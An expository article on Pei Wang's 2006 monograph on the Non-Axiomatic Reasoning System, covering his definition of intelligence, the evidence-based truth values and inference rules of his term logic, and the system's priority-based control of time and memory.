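# Pei Wang's "Rigid Flexibility: The Logic of Intelligence" (2006)

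## Origins of the book and its definition of intelligence, 1983 to 2006

*Rigid Flexibility: The Logic of Intelligence* is a monograph by the computer scientist Pei Wang on how to build a thinking machine. Springer published it in August 2006 in its Applied Logic Series, at about 400 pages. The machine is a computer program called the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), and the book explains its design and the theory behind it. The wider aim is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a single machine that can take on problems of any kind, unlike ordinary software, which does one job.

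In *Rigid Flexibility*, Wang (2006) grants that the mind is complicated and that computers were weak, but he suspects that fifty years of research had also been heading in the wrong direction, because researchers were copying human behaviour or solving practical problems. He wants them to build systems that follow the same principle as the human mind, which he takes to be adaptation under a permanent shortage of knowledge, time and memory. Standard tools, including predicate logic (the logic of modern mathematics), probability theory and the theory of computation, all assume at some point that this shortage does not exist, so he sets out to replace them. His boldest claim is that one fairly simple mechanism produces reasoning, learning, perceiving, remembering, planning and decision making, so researchers need not build them separately.

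Part I of the book argues for a definition of intelligence. Part II describes the logic of NARS and how it manages memory and time, Part III compares the system with rival theories, and Part IV collects results and plans. Wang admits that the arrangement is awkward, since he introduces ideas in Part II but fully defends them only in Part III. He justifies it by saying that each component of NARS addresses several problems at once and makes little sense without the others. He suggests reading Part II quickly and coming back to it.

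### From Peking University to print

Wang became interested in artificial intelligence in the early 1980s, as an undergraduate at Peking University, and began work on NARS in 1983. The subject was new in China and the university had no course on it, so he read what he could find and talked to friends. He gives much of the credit to the mood there just after the Cultural Revolution, when students were challenging received theories in every field, and doubts that he would have taken the same path anywhere else. His adviser, Xu Zhuoqun, taught a course on operating systems, which divide a computer's processor and memory among competing jobs. Wang took his idea of how a mind might ration its own resources from that course. His 1986 master's thesis, listed in his *Curriculum Vitae* as *A Reasoning System Capable of Handling Uncertainty*, described a first prototype.

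In the summer of 1986 a fellow student talked Wang into helping to translate *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book on minds, machines and self-reference. Wang found many of his own ideas in it and wrote to Hofstadter. The two exchanged papers, and Hofstadter arranged a place for Wang in his research group at Indiana University. Wang arrived in 1991 and completed his doctorate at the end of 1995 with a dissertation on NARS. He did not get a research post afterwards, so he worked for three companies, mostly on expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules within a narrow field), and continued to work on NARS in his own time.

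In April 1998 Wang answered an advertisement for people with "a passion for making computers think" from Intelligenesis, later called Webmind. Ben Goertzel had co-founded the start-up to build a general-purpose AI out of several techniques. Wang adapted NARS to serve as its inference engine, the part that draws conclusions. He and Goertzel argued about many things, pleasantly by Wang's account. The company ran out of money in April 2001, and Wang moved to a teaching post at Temple University in Philadelphia.

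Wang finished the first version of the book in the summer of 2003. Several publishers rejected it before it reached Dov Gabbay, the managing editor of the Applied Logic Series, and two anonymous reviewers who liked it. In the acknowledgments, Wang says he had kept working on his ideas for over two decades "without major signs of acceptance from the AI community". This may be one reason why he devotes so much of the book to defining the problem of AI before trying to solve it.

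### What a definition has to do

A researcher who wants to reproduce intelligence on a computer must already have decided, knowingly or not, what to reproduce. That decision determines which assumptions are acceptable and what counts as success. Sciences usually arrive at good definitions late, and Wang concedes that any current definition of intelligence will need revising. He therefore asks for a working definition that is precise enough to guide a project and that a researcher can adopt without believing it captures the whole everyday concept.

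Wang compares the field to a party of climbers at the foot of a mountain, with no map and the peak hidden in cloud. If they wait for someone to prove which path is shortest, they will never set off, but choosing at random would be foolish when they can read other people's reports. Some paths lead nowhere, and others lead to interesting places, even to treasure, but not to the peak. This last possibility matters for his argument because it lets him accept that an approach has produced valuable results while denying that it leads to a thinking machine.

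Wang judges definitions by four tests borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1950 wanted to replace the vague notion of probability with an exact one. A definition is sharp if it separates intelligent systems from unintelligent ones without relying on words as vague as "mind" or "consciousness". It is faithful if it agrees with common usage, in which normal people are intelligent and most animals and machines are much less so, or not at all. It is fruitful if a builder can use it to decide what to assume and what to ignore, and simple if it is short enough for its consequences to be worked out. Because these tests can conflict, Wang describes definitions as better or worse and never calls one the right definition.

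Faithfulness is the loosest of the four. Wang allows a definition to conflict with common sense if it is true to the "deep meaning" of a concept, citing Einstein, whose concepts of "time" and "space" differ from the everyday ones. Physicists accepted Einstein's concepts because the theory that used them made successful predictions, so an appeal to deep meaning should also be judged by its eventual results.

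### Five kinds of likeness

AI researchers want to build computers that resemble the human mind in some way. Wang divides the field into five schools, according to whether they seek this resemblance in structure, behaviour, capability, function or principle.

Researchers who define intelligence by structure try to simulate the brain. The brain's complexity makes this very hard, but Wang's main objection would hold however good hardware became. He wants to understand intelligence in general, and a model is useful for that because it leaves things out. A perfect copy of a brain leaves nothing out, so it cannot show which features of the brain matter for thinking and which are accidents of biology. People would learn far more from a machine that was quite unlike a brain but that they still recognised as intelligent. This is a persuasive argument about explanation, but it does not show that the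 copy would fail to think. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, regard an exact digital copy of the brain as an almost sure way to build AGI, given good enough scanners and computers.

The behavioural school descends from Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a computer indistinguishable from a person in conversation deserves to be called intelligent. Wang asks whether passing the test is sufficient, possible and necessary. He agrees with Turing that it is sufficient, and rejects the argument of the philosopher John Searle that programs lack the brain's causal power to produce intentionality, the property of being about something. Wang replies that Searle never convincingly shows why thinking could not be described at a level above biology. He doubts that a machine could pass the test. No machine could store an answer to every question in advance, so it would have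 to compose its answers, and to do that as a person does, it would need human experience, which means a body that feels human and a life among people who treat it as one of them. Language models have since weakened this argument by learning to converse fluently from text, without any such life. Wang's argument that passing is not necessary has held up better. The test detects only human intelligence, and if it served as the definition, an extraterrestrial would be ruled out merely because it had not grown up on Earth. Turing himself never said that passing was necessary.

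Others define intelligence by what it can accomplish. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called it "the ability to solve hard problems". Wang asks for whom the problems must be hard. If they must be hard for people, then a database program is already intelligent, since nobody can manage a million records as well. If they must be hard for computers, then AI is whatever computers cannot yet do, and each success removes a problem from the field. Problems that share only their difficulty do not have enough in common to support a science.

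The functional school divides intelligence into functions such as search, reasoning, learning and planning, and looks for an efficient algorithm for each. Wang doubts that tools developed under different assumptions will ever fit together. He observes that one can grow a tree but not a leaf alone, although the leaf is much simpler. The comparison cannot settle whether a mind is like a tree in this respect, but a working system that produced all the functions from one mechanism would.

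Wang places himself in the school of principle, whose members try to derive the mind's many abilities from a few general rules. A well-known example is Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, which holds that a sensible agent does not weigh every consequence of every choice. *Objective and Path*, a page of Wang's lecture notes, lists the school's attractions as simplicity, elegance, consistency and identity. Identity here means that AI gets its own subject matter and stops being a label for advanced programming. Wang acknowledges that none of the proposed principles had explained the mind, and that psychologists had shown that people regularly violate logic and probability theory, the usual standards of rationality. In response, he questions whether those standards suit a mind that is short of knowledge and time.

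### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability "to adapt to its environment and to work with insufficient knowledge and resources". He still defended this idea in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), using the same four tests.

The systems in question are information systems, whose activities one can describe without saying what they are made of. People, computers and many animals qualify. Such a system has tasks to carry out and beliefs about how its actions bear on them, and all its internal work takes time and memory. Wang starts here because he wants to know whether a computer could be intelligent or only simulate intelligence. He holds that intelligence is like arithmetic, which a computer can actually do, and unlike a hurricane, which it can only simulate without moving any air. Computer arithmetic is real because a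 sum does not depend on whether one does it with stones, an abacus or a chip.

An adaptive system changes its behaviour according to its experience to do its tasks better, on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Wang contrasts it with an instinctive system, which behaves the same way whatever has happened to it, and an erratic system, which changes for reasons unrelated to its experience. Adaptation helps in a world that is mostly regular, has exceptions, and changes slowly enough for the system to keep up. In a world that never changes, an instinctive system built for the job is more efficient, and in a completely random world nothing works in the long run.

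Adaptation alone would be too weak a requirement, since a machine that only tunes a few of its own settings meets it. The rest of the definition, which Wang turns into an explicit assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR), adds three conditions. The system must be finite, with a constant capacity for processing information. It must work in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and every task has some time limit. It must also be open, accepting any input that its language can express, including information that contradicts its beliefs and questions that it cannot answer with certainty.

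The conditions make demands on a designer, even though they may look trivial because every physical computer is finite. Programmers normally make sure that a program's limited knowledge and resources are enough for the tasks they expect, and the program refuses any other task or waits for a human to intervene. Under AIKR, the system must itself handle a full memory, an urgent request in the middle of another job, and evidence against an old belief, all as normal events. The two halves of the definition also support each other. A system that knew everything and had unlimited time would have no reason to adapt, and one that lacked both but never changed would be acting as if its knowledge and time were sufficient.

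### Capable but not intelligent

By Wang's definition, a pocket calculator has no intelligence, because it has all the knowledge and time its sums require and it never changes. It is better at sums than an intelligent system would be, since it is always right. Wang says that people should use a reliable method when one exists and they have enough resources to run it.

When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people saw this as a triumph of AI. Wang questions whether winning is a good criterion for intelligence. He asks the reader to imagine a game small enough for a supercomputer to search every line of play but too large for any person to do the same. People would need intelligence to play it, and would improve as they noticed patterns. The search program would be unbeatable from its first move and would never learn anything. If winning were the criterion,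 the program would be the most intelligent player, a conclusion few people would want to accept.

Under Wang's definition, a newly started NARS counts as intelligent even though its memory is empty and it can do nothing useful. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book by Wang, explains why present skills are a better guide to intelligence in people than in computers. Human beings start life with similar innate abilities, so what a person can do at a given age is a fair sign of how well that person learns. A computer's present skills reveal little about what it can learn, because its builders can install whatever skills they like.

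Wang thinks the definition meets his four tests, and its simplicity is hard to dispute. It is also reasonably faithful to common usage. It separates people from ordinary software, and it treats animals as intelligent to a lesser degree because they also adapt when knowledge and resources are short. However, it provides no scale for measuring these degrees.

It is more doubtful that the definition is sharp. Wang would have an examiner ask whether a computer system manages its own memory, whether it can work under a range of time limits, and whether it restricts what people may tell it or ask it. These are good questions, but the answers come in degrees. Openness also depends on the system's language. A program whose language can express only chess positions could accept everything expressible in it and still be closed to the rest of the world. Wang can reply that a richer language makes a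 system more intelligent, but then the definition describes degrees of intelligence instead of drawing a sharp line.

To show that his definition is fruitful, Wang points to NARS, whose main components he derives from it. This shows that the definition can guide the design of a system. Whether it leads to an intelligent one depends on what the finished system can do, and in 2006 Wang still described NARS as "an on-going project".

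### A reasoning system without axioms

A designer could try to implement Wang's definition of intelligence in several ways. The mind might be treated as a point moving through a space of many numerical dimensions, as in most work on neural networks, or as a set of algorithms operating on stored data. Wang chose a reasoning system, whose state is a collection of sentences and which changes by applying rules that derive new sentences from old ones. He regards this framework as convenient, though neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence. Sentences can express complicated situations that would take a huge number of dimensions to represent. The rules don't depend on subject matter, which prevents the designer from adding tricks that work in only one domain. Most importantly, each inference is a small, complete step, so a system short of time can stop after any step and keep what it has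 derived, whereas an algorithm halted midway often leaves nothing usable.

Wang defines reasoning broadly enough to include learning, categorising and planning, in response to the objection that most thinking does not look like reasoning. Pennachin and Goertzel accordingly group NARS with the systems that treat practically every mental process as a kind of logical reasoning. They add that its strong emphasis on how beliefs form from experience distinguishes it from many traditional logic-based programs, whose programmers type the knowledge in.

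The traditional reasoning system begins with axioms, which are true, will stay true, and already contain everything the system needs to know. Its rules never lead from truth to falsehood and suffice to answer every legitimate question. Its memory holds all the axioms and intermediate results, and some algorithm always delivers the answer in time. Leibniz, Boole and Hilbert hoped for such a system, and many AI researchers took it as a model of human thought. AIKR contradicts every part of this description. NARS treats no statement about the world as an axiom. It bases each belief on the evidence so far and records that evidence in numbers attached to the belief, which later experience can overturn. An inference is valid if the premises provide evidence for the conclusion, even if the conclusion turns out to be wrong.

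*Reasoning System and Logic*, a page from Wang's teaching, explains the mismatch historically. Logicians developed mathematical logic as a foundation for mathematics and never meant it to capture reasoning in general. Many non-classical logics and machine-learning systems give up the assumption of sufficiency in some respects and keep it in others. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Chapter 3, calls these "semi-axiomatic". Wang acknowledges their achievements but thinks that nobody can simply combine them into a general-purpose reasoner, because each depends on special assumptions about its environment and itself.

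NARS is non-axiomatic but still formal. Its designer fixes its exact grammar and rules of inference in advance, and experience does not alter them. The order in which the system applies the rules varies with the task, the time available and whatever else the system is working on. The book's title probably refers to this combination of rigid steps and flexible processes.

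## The logic of the book: how beliefs are weighed and combined

For NARS to record the evidence for its beliefs in numbers, Wang needed a logic that defines exactly what counts as evidence for a statement and how to measure the amount. He thought modern predicate logic was badly suited to this, so he based his own Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) on the older tradition of Aristotle's syllogisms.

### The raven paradox

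In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that two assumptions most people would accept lead to the odd result that a white shoe supports the claim "all ravens are black". The first assumption, known as Nicod's criterion, is that a general claim is supported by its instances, so a black raven supports "all ravens are black". The second is that evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms any logically equivalent hypothesis, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* lists among Hempel's conditions for any account of confirmation. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A white shoe is an instance of the latter, so it supports both.

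In *Syntax and Semantics*, a page of lecture notes, Wang treats the paradox as a problem for predicate logic. In that logic, "ravens are black" means "for everything in the domain, if it is a raven, then it is black", so the statement is as much about shoes as about ravens. A term logic keeps the sentence's original grammar, in which a copula (a linking word such as "is" or "are") joins a subject to a predicate, so the statement is about ravens. Black ravens are evidence for it, ravens of other colours are evidence against it, and shoes are irrelevant.

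Wang therefore gives up the equivalence between "ravens are black" and "non-black things are not ravens", and shows where it fails in chapter 5, *Higher-Order Inference*. A raven that is not black is a counterexample to both claims, but black ravens support the first and white shoes support the second. This difference has no effect in classical logic, where a universal statement is true as long as it has no counterexamples, however many favourable cases it has.

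Many philosophers keep the equivalence condition and accept that a white shoe supports the claim about ravens by a negligible amount. One could also keep predicate logic and reject the condition just for evidence. Wang says only that this repair is hard in predicate logic and easy in a term logic, so the paradox gives him a reason to try term logic but does not show that term logic is necessary.

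Wang uses the same idea to defend a famous error in Peter Wason's selection task. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only the vowel and the odd number could refute the rule, yet people commonly pick the vowel and the even number. Wang argues that this is not a fallacy if favourable cases also count as evidence, because a vowel behind the even number would support the rule. That explains why people turn over the even number, but not why they ignore the odd number, which could supply evidence against the rule.

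### Instances, properties and evidence

The simplest sentence in Narsese, the formal language of NARS, is the inheritance statement "S → P", which means roughly "S is a kind of P". In the third chapter, *The Core Logic*, Wang defines the arrow by only two properties. It is reflexive, so every term inherits from itself, and transitive, so "S → M" and "M → P" imply "S → P".

Wang first builds an idealised logic, NAL-0, in which every statement is either true or false and the system's experience is a finite set of statements. If that experience consists of "apple → fruit" and "fruit → plant", the system can derive "apple → plant". These three statements are true, as are trivial ones like "apple → apple", and all others are false. "Orange → fruit" is false because nothing in the system's experience is about oranges. Wang uses NAL-0 to define the vocabulary of the full logic and does not intend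 NARS to reason this way.

Every term has an extension, which contains its known instances and kinds, and an intension, which contains its known properties and the more general terms above it. In the example, the extension of "fruit" includes "apple", and its intension includes "plant". Wang points out that "S → P" is true exactly when P's extension includes all of S's extension or, equivalently, when S's intension includes all of P's intension. The relation is called "inheritance" because P inherits the instances of S, and S inherits the properties of P.

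In the real world the overlap is usually partial, and this is where evidence comes in. Each known instance of S is a piece of positive evidence for "S → P" if it is also an instance of P, and negative evidence if it is not. Each known property of P is positive evidence if S has it too, and negative evidence if S lacks it. Writing E for extension and I for intension, the amounts are:

w⁺ = |E(S) ∩ E(P)| + |I(P) ∩ I(S)|

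w⁻ = |E(S) − E(P)| + |I(P) − I(S)|

w = w⁺ + w⁻

The claim "dolphins are fish", for example, has two pieces of positive evidence, because dolphins have fins and live in water as fish do, and one piece of negative evidence, because they have no gills. Nicod's criterion counts only instances as evidence, while Wang's definition also counts shared properties. Once the system has added the two kinds together, the total doesn't show how much came from each, so the number attached to "ravens are black" need not be the proportion of ravens that are black. Wang wants the two kinds merged by default, but a higher layer of the logic can express a claim about instances alone.

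### Truth as a summary of experience

Logicians usually explain truth with a model, a description of how things are. A word stands for an object in the model, and a sentence is true if it matches the facts there. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang objects that a system with insufficient knowledge and resources cannot assume a complete and consistent description of its environment, because it has only its experience. So in his experience-grounded semantics, the truth-value of a statement measures the support that experience gives it, and the meaning of a term consists of its experienced relations with other terms. *A Show of Two Semantics* illustrates the contrast with a flower in a pot. The usual view takes the word "flower" to mean the flower itself, while Wang takes its meaning to be its links to terms like "plant" and "blossom".

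In Wang's logic, truth is relative to the believer. Wang imagines someone on a small island with one black swan. That person may know that most of the world's swans are white, but "swans are black" should still have a higher frequency than "swans are white", because the person keeps meeting a black swan. Each sighting counts as new evidence, even when it is the same bird. The belief helps the person anticipate the next encounter, which suits an adaptive system, but it does not accurately describe the world's swans.

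### Frequency, confidence and expectation

A truth-value in NAL is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive:

f = w⁺/w

One number is not enough to describe the evidence for a belief. Suppose one system has seen 10 ravens, 9 of them black, and another has seen 10,000 ravens, 9,000 of them black. Both have a frequency of 0.9, but seeing one more white raven would lower the first system's frequency to 0.82 and barely change the second's.

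Wang therefore wants a second number that grows with the amount of evidence. He considers comparing the evidence so far with all the evidence the system will ever get, but an open system never stops receiving evidence, and any finite amount is nothing beside an infinite future. So he looks only a fixed distance ahead, to the next k pieces of evidence, and defines confidence as:

c = w/(w + k)

By default k is 1, so the 10 ravens give a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91, and the 10,000 ravens give 0.9999. Confidence never quite reaches 1, so any belief about the world can be revised. Confidence also determines how much the frequency can vary in the near future. After the next k pieces of evidence, the frequency must lie in an interval of width 1 − c, which for the 10 ravens runs from 0.82 to 0.91.

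The word "confidence" may mislead readers who know statistics. High confidence only makes a belief less sensitive to new evidence. In *Measurements of Uncertainty*, another page of his lecture notes, Wang warns that it does not bring the belief closer to reality, or its frequency closer to a true probability. Ten thousand ravens from one unusual valley would produce as much confidence as ten thousand from all over the world.

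If k is 1, a truth-value of (0.75, 0.80) in NARS is equivalent to three successes in four clean tests. Most beliefs do not come from counting, however. The system may have derived the truth-value from other beliefs, or a user may have typed it in. Wang compares this to calling a cord three metres long, which people do without laying three metre-sticks end to end.

To choose between answers, the system needs to combine the two numbers into one. Wang calls it expectation:

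e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

This moves the frequency towards 0.5, the point of no preference, and moves it further when confidence is low. A claim that has passed its only test has a frequency of 1 but an expectation of 0.75. The two raven samples have expectations of 0.86 and 0.90. If k were 2, the formula would become Laplace's law of succession, an eighteenth-century rule that estimates the chance of another success as (w⁺ + 1)/(w + 2).

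Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and thinks no value is best in general. To show its effect, he compares two rival answers, one that succeeded in two of two trials and one that succeeded in five of six. A system with k = 1 prefers the first, with scores of 0.83 and 0.79, while a more cautious system with k = 10 prefers the second, with scores of 0.58 and 0.63.

### Revision and double counting

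When two separate bodies of evidence bear on the same statement, NARS adds them, a step Wang calls revision. If 9 of the first 10 ravens are black and 3 of the next 4 are black, the total is 12 of 14, which gives a frequency of 0.86 and a confidence of 0.93. NARS stores truth-values rather than counts, so it calculates the amount of evidence, w, from the confidence, c, using w = kc/(1 − c).

Revision raises confidence even when the two bodies of evidence contradict each other, because confidence measures only the amount of evidence, and revision pools both bodies. The disagreement shows up in the frequency, which falls between the two old values, closer to the one with more evidence.

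Adding two bodies of evidence is legitimate only if they do not overlap. Otherwise one observation could support a belief directly and then again through another belief, until weak evidence produced high confidence. To guard against this, NARS gives each incoming judgment its own serial number and gives each conclusion a list made by interleaving the lists of its premises. If two judgments share a number, the system does not merge them. If it has to choose between two such judgments about the same statement, it takes the one with the higher confidence.

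The guard can miss shared evidence because the lists have a fixed maximum length, and the system cuts off whatever does not fit. With a limit of four numbers, the system can detect a common source one or two steps back but may miss an older one. Wang says that a system with limited memory cannot fully solve this problem, and that people cannot remember all their evidence either. The guard can also be too strict, since one shared number prevents revision even if the rest of the evidence is new. It also does not detect repetition that happens outside the system. If two people pass on the same rumour, the two inputs get different numbers and NARS treats them as independent evidence.

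### Deduction, induction and abduction

Revision combines judgments about the same statement. NARS derives a new statement from two judgments that share a term by linking the two terms they do not share. This step is a deduction, an induction or an abduction, depending on whether the shared term is the subject or predicate of each judgment. Wang takes these names from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

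| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | M → P (f₁, c₁) and S → M (f₂, c₂) | S → P | f₁f₂ | f₁c₁f₂c₂ |
| Induction | M → P (f₁, c₁) and M → S (f₂, c₂) | S → P | f₁ | c₁f₂c₂/(c₁f₂c₂ + k) |
| Abduction | P → M (f₁, c₁) and S → M (f₂, c₂) | S → P | f₂ | f₁c₁c₂/(f₁c₁c₂ + k) |

Deduction applies a general belief to a particular kind. If birds have feathers and robins are birds, then robins have feathers. Induction generalises from a shared instance. If swans are birds and swans swim, then perhaps birds swim. Abduction works from a shared property. If dolphins and fish both swim, that is some reason to think that dolphins are fish.

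In induction and abduction, the shared term supplies at most one unit of evidence (w ≤ 1), so the conclusion's confidence, w/(w + k), cannot exceed 1/(1 + k), which is 0.5 when k is 1. Wang warns against counting each swan as a separate unit of evidence. A system may have watched a million swans swim and be almost certain that swans swim, but for the claim that birds swim, "swan" is a single example. The confidence of a deductive conclusion, by contrast, approaches 1 as its premises approach certainty. The limit on induction and abduction applies only to confidence, so an inductive conclusion can still have a frequency of 1.

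Philosophers since David Hume have asked what justifies induction. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang says that his semantics solves the problem, because an inductive conclusion is assigned only as much truth as its evidence supports. This makes the induction rule valid in his sense, but it does not assure us that birds not yet observed will behave like those already seen. For that, Wang relies on the assumption behind all adaptation, that the future will resemble the past.

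In an example adapted from *The Core Logic*, with k set to 1, NARS starts with "swan → bird" and "swan → swimmer", each with truth-value (1, 0.9). Induction multiplies 0.9 by 0.9 to get 0.81 units of evidence, all positive. The confidence is 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45, so NARS concludes "bird → swimmer" (1, 0.45).

NARS then learns that sparrows are birds (1, 0.9) and that sparrows do not swim, which it stores as "sparrow → swimmer" (0, 0.9). Induction now gives "bird → swimmer" (0, 0.45). The swan and the sparrow are separate evidence, so revision adds the 0.81 units of positive evidence to the 0.81 units of negative evidence, which gives (0.5, 0.62). Given "robin → bird" (1, 0.9), deduction then concludes "robin → swimmer" with a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.5 × 0.62 × 1 × 0.9, or about 0.28. The expectation is exactly 0.5, so the system has no basis for predicting whether robins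 swim, which seems right on this evidence.

In Wang's own version, the birds include a seagull, which swims, and the one that does not swim is a robin. "Birds swim" gets a truth value of (0.67, 0.71), and deduction gives "geese swim" (0.67, 0.43). The 0.67 for geese comes from evidence about other birds, and Wang points out that it does not mean that 67 per cent of geese can swim.

The same rules also work backwards from questions. If someone asks whether geese swim, and NARS's only relevant belief is that geese are birds, it derives the question of whether birds swim, because it could deduce an answer about geese from the answer to that question.

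The formulas support weaker conclusions from negative information than from positive information. Suppose NARS believes that birds are not mammals, "bird → mammal" (0, 0.9), and that robins are birds. The deduction formula multiplies by the frequency of 0, so the conclusion about robins and mammals has zero confidence, although Aristotle's logic would validly conclude that robins are not mammals. The higher layers of NAL can avoid this by rewriting the belief as a positive statement about not being a mammal. A related problem is harder to avoid. If ravens are black and this bird is not black, classical logic concludes with certainty that it is not a raven. In NAL the step is an abduction, so its confidence cannot exceed 0.5. This limit is one consequence of treating "ravens are black" and its contrapositive as different claims.

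### Where the formulas come from

Wang derives the truth functions partly by logic and partly by judgment. He first treats every quantity as either 0 or 1 and works out the conclusion for each case. In induction, the shared term is positive evidence only if both premises are wholly true and certain, so w⁺ is "f₁ and c₁ and f₂ and c₂". The term still counts as evidence if f₁ is 0, so w is "c₁ and f₂ and c₂". He then extends the Boolean operators to the values between 0 and 1: "x and y" becomes xy, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. Dividing w⁺ by w leaves f₁, which is the frequency in the table.

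Wang chose these operators because any other continuous and strictly increasing version of "and" or "or" is a rescaling of his, and because multiplication suits quantities that do not constrain one another. The four numbers in two premises meet that condition if the premises rest on separate evidence. But several Boolean expressions can fit the same extreme cases, and Wang picks the ones that are simple and have a natural interpretation. He says that the method "is not a mathematical proof" and that he had changed some of the functions between versions of NARS.

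The formulas pass one consistency check. NARS can also reach "birds swim" indirectly, by reversing "swans are birds" into a weak belief that birds are swans and then applying deduction. This gives the same frequency as induction and a slightly lower confidence, 0.43 against 0.45. Wang takes the agreement as a sign that he has not invented each function separately. This is a fair point about coherence, but coherent formulas can still weigh evidence badly. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) still gives the deduction function as the standard one.

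### From simple statements to actions

Everything so far belongs to NAL-1, whose terms are single words, and the book adds seven more layers. In *First-Order Inference*, its fourth chapter, Wang introduces NAL-2, which can express similarity and can distinguish individuals ("Tweety is a bird") and properties ("ravens are black") from kinds. NAL-3 builds compound terms such as "yellow bird", and NAL-4 handles relations such as "acid corrodes metal", which critics had long said a term logic could not express. NAL-5 lets a statement serve as a term inside another statement, as in "John knows that whales are mammals", and adds negation, "and", "or" and "if". NAL-6 adds variables, so the system can distinguish "every key can open a lock" from "there is a key that can open every lock". NAL-7 adds "before", "after" and "when", so the system can treat new information as evidence of a change in the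 world, not only as a correction to an old belief. In NAL-8, some events are operations that the system can carry out, and its beliefs about their conditions and effects have truth-values like any others. Wang reuses the NAL-1 truth functions for many of the new rules and designs others by the same method.

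## Working with limited time and memory, and the case against standard theories

The rules of NAL determine what NARS may conclude from two sentences, but not which two sentences it should use next. A system with many thousands of beliefs cannot try every pair. In Chapter 6 of *Rigid Flexibility*, Wang describes a separate control mechanism that makes this choice. His disagreement with theoretical computer science comes from how that mechanism works.

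### Tasks, beliefs and concepts

NARS accepts three kinds of sentence. A judgment is new information, a question is a request for a belief, and a goal is a statement that the system should make true. Each becomes a task, a piece of work that competes with others for time. The system also stores each judgment in memory as a belief, which can remain long after the system has stopped working on the task. At any moment the system has a few active tasks and far more passive beliefs.

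Each inference step combines one task with one belief. NARS reasons forward from new judgments to conclusions, and backward from questions and goals to further questions and goals. Wang's design needs both directions. With forward inference alone, NARS would have to derive everything it could and might still not reach the answer. Backward inference alone would never produce an answer, because only the forward rules have truth functions.

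Term logic makes it easier to find a belief to combine with a task, since two sentences can normally combine only if they share a term. NARS therefore stores its tasks and beliefs by term, in units called concepts. "Ravens are birds" goes under both "raven" and "bird". Every step takes place inside a single concept, so the system never has to search all of its memory for a relevant belief.

### Sharing out time

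Ideally, NARS would maximise the total satisfaction of its goals, each weighted by its importance. It cannot work out how each small decision would affect that total, so it relies on experience and gives every concept, task and belief a priority between 0 and 1. A task with priority 0.8 gets about twice as many steps as one with priority 0.4. How soon either task gets an answer depends on what else is competing for those steps.

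If priorities never fell, old tasks would collect more time than new ones. Each priority therefore has a durability, a factor between 0 and 1 by which the system multiplies the priority after a fixed interval. For a task with initial priority u and constant durability d, the total share of time is proportional to −u/ln d. This value is 1.3 for an urgent task with initial priority 0.9 and durability 0.5. It is 2.8 for a less urgent task with initial priority 0.3 and durability 0.9, so the less urgent task gets more time in total.

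Wang stores these items in a data structure he calls a bag. A bag has a fixed capacity and two main operations. "Take out" returns one item at random, with a probability roughly proportional to its priority. "Put in" adds an item, first removing the lowest-priority one if the bag is full. Memory is a bag of concepts, and each concept contains a bag of tasks and a bag of beliefs.

Both operations can take a small constant time however many items the bag holds. Wang doesn't describe the implementation, but one method would be to sort items into a fixed number of priority levels. The program would choose a level, giving more weight to higher or fuller ones, and take any item from it. The time needed would then depend on the number of levels, not the number of items.

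With these parts in place, NARS repeats one short cycle for as long as it runs:

1. Move new tasks from the input buffer into the concepts they mention.
2. Draw a concept from memory, then a task and a belief from that concept.
3. Apply whichever rules fit the pair.
4. Adjust the priority and durability of the concept, task and belief, and put all three back.
5. Send the results to the input buffer as new tasks, and report any result that is the best answer so far to a user's question.

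The random draw is a compromise between treating all options equally, which would ignore what the system has learned about them, and always pursuing the most promising one, which would teach the system nothing about the others. Wang compares his method to the "parallel terraced scan" of Hofstadter's group, which explores many paths at once and moves faster along those that look better.

In step 4, a belief that supplies a good answer should gain priority, and the question it answered should lose some. Wang calls this assessment the subtlest part of the control mechanism, yet he describes it only in general terms and concedes that his functions are "by no means optimal". This is a serious gap in the book, because a system with badly set priorities would spend its time on trivia even if its logic were perfect.

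### Following one question

In *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, Wang (2021) gives an example of how answers change, but leaves out the control steps. NARS has been told that birds are animals, that robins are birds and that Tweety is a robin, each with truth-value (1, 0.9). Suppose a user now asks whether Tweety is an animal. The question goes into the concepts "Tweety" and "animal", where it remains pending.

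In some later cycle, NARS may pair the question with the belief that Tweety is a robin and derive a new question, whether robins are animals. In another cycle, it may pair the original question with the belief that birds are animals and derive the question of whether Tweety is a bird. Either would lead to an answer. If the question about robins comes up first, then after a few more steps NARS concludes that robins are animals (1, 0.81), then that Tweety is an animal (1, 0.73), and reports this to the user. It may have worked on a hundred unrelated tasks between these steps.

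The question stays in memory at a lower priority, so the answer can still change. In Wang's example, NARS later receives a judgment that Tweety is not an animal, with truth-value (0, 0.9). Revision combines it with the earlier conclusion to give (0.23, 0.92). NARS would report this as a better answer because it rests on more evidence, even though it now suggests that Tweety is not an animal. Further inference carries the conflict back to the original facts, lowering the frequency of "Tweety is a robin" to 0.93 and that of "robins are birds" to 0.96.

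The outcome could be different if many higher-priority tasks arrived at once. The question about Tweety might then fall to the bottom of a full bag and be removed before NARS found any answer. If NARS had instead just been working on robins, the relevant beliefs would have a high priority and the answer would probably come sooner.

Meanwhile, the question of whether Tweety is a bird may stay in memory after the question that led to it is gone. Wang argues that keeping it will benefit an adaptive system when similar questions come up later, though doing so would be wasteful if NARS existed only to answer its users.

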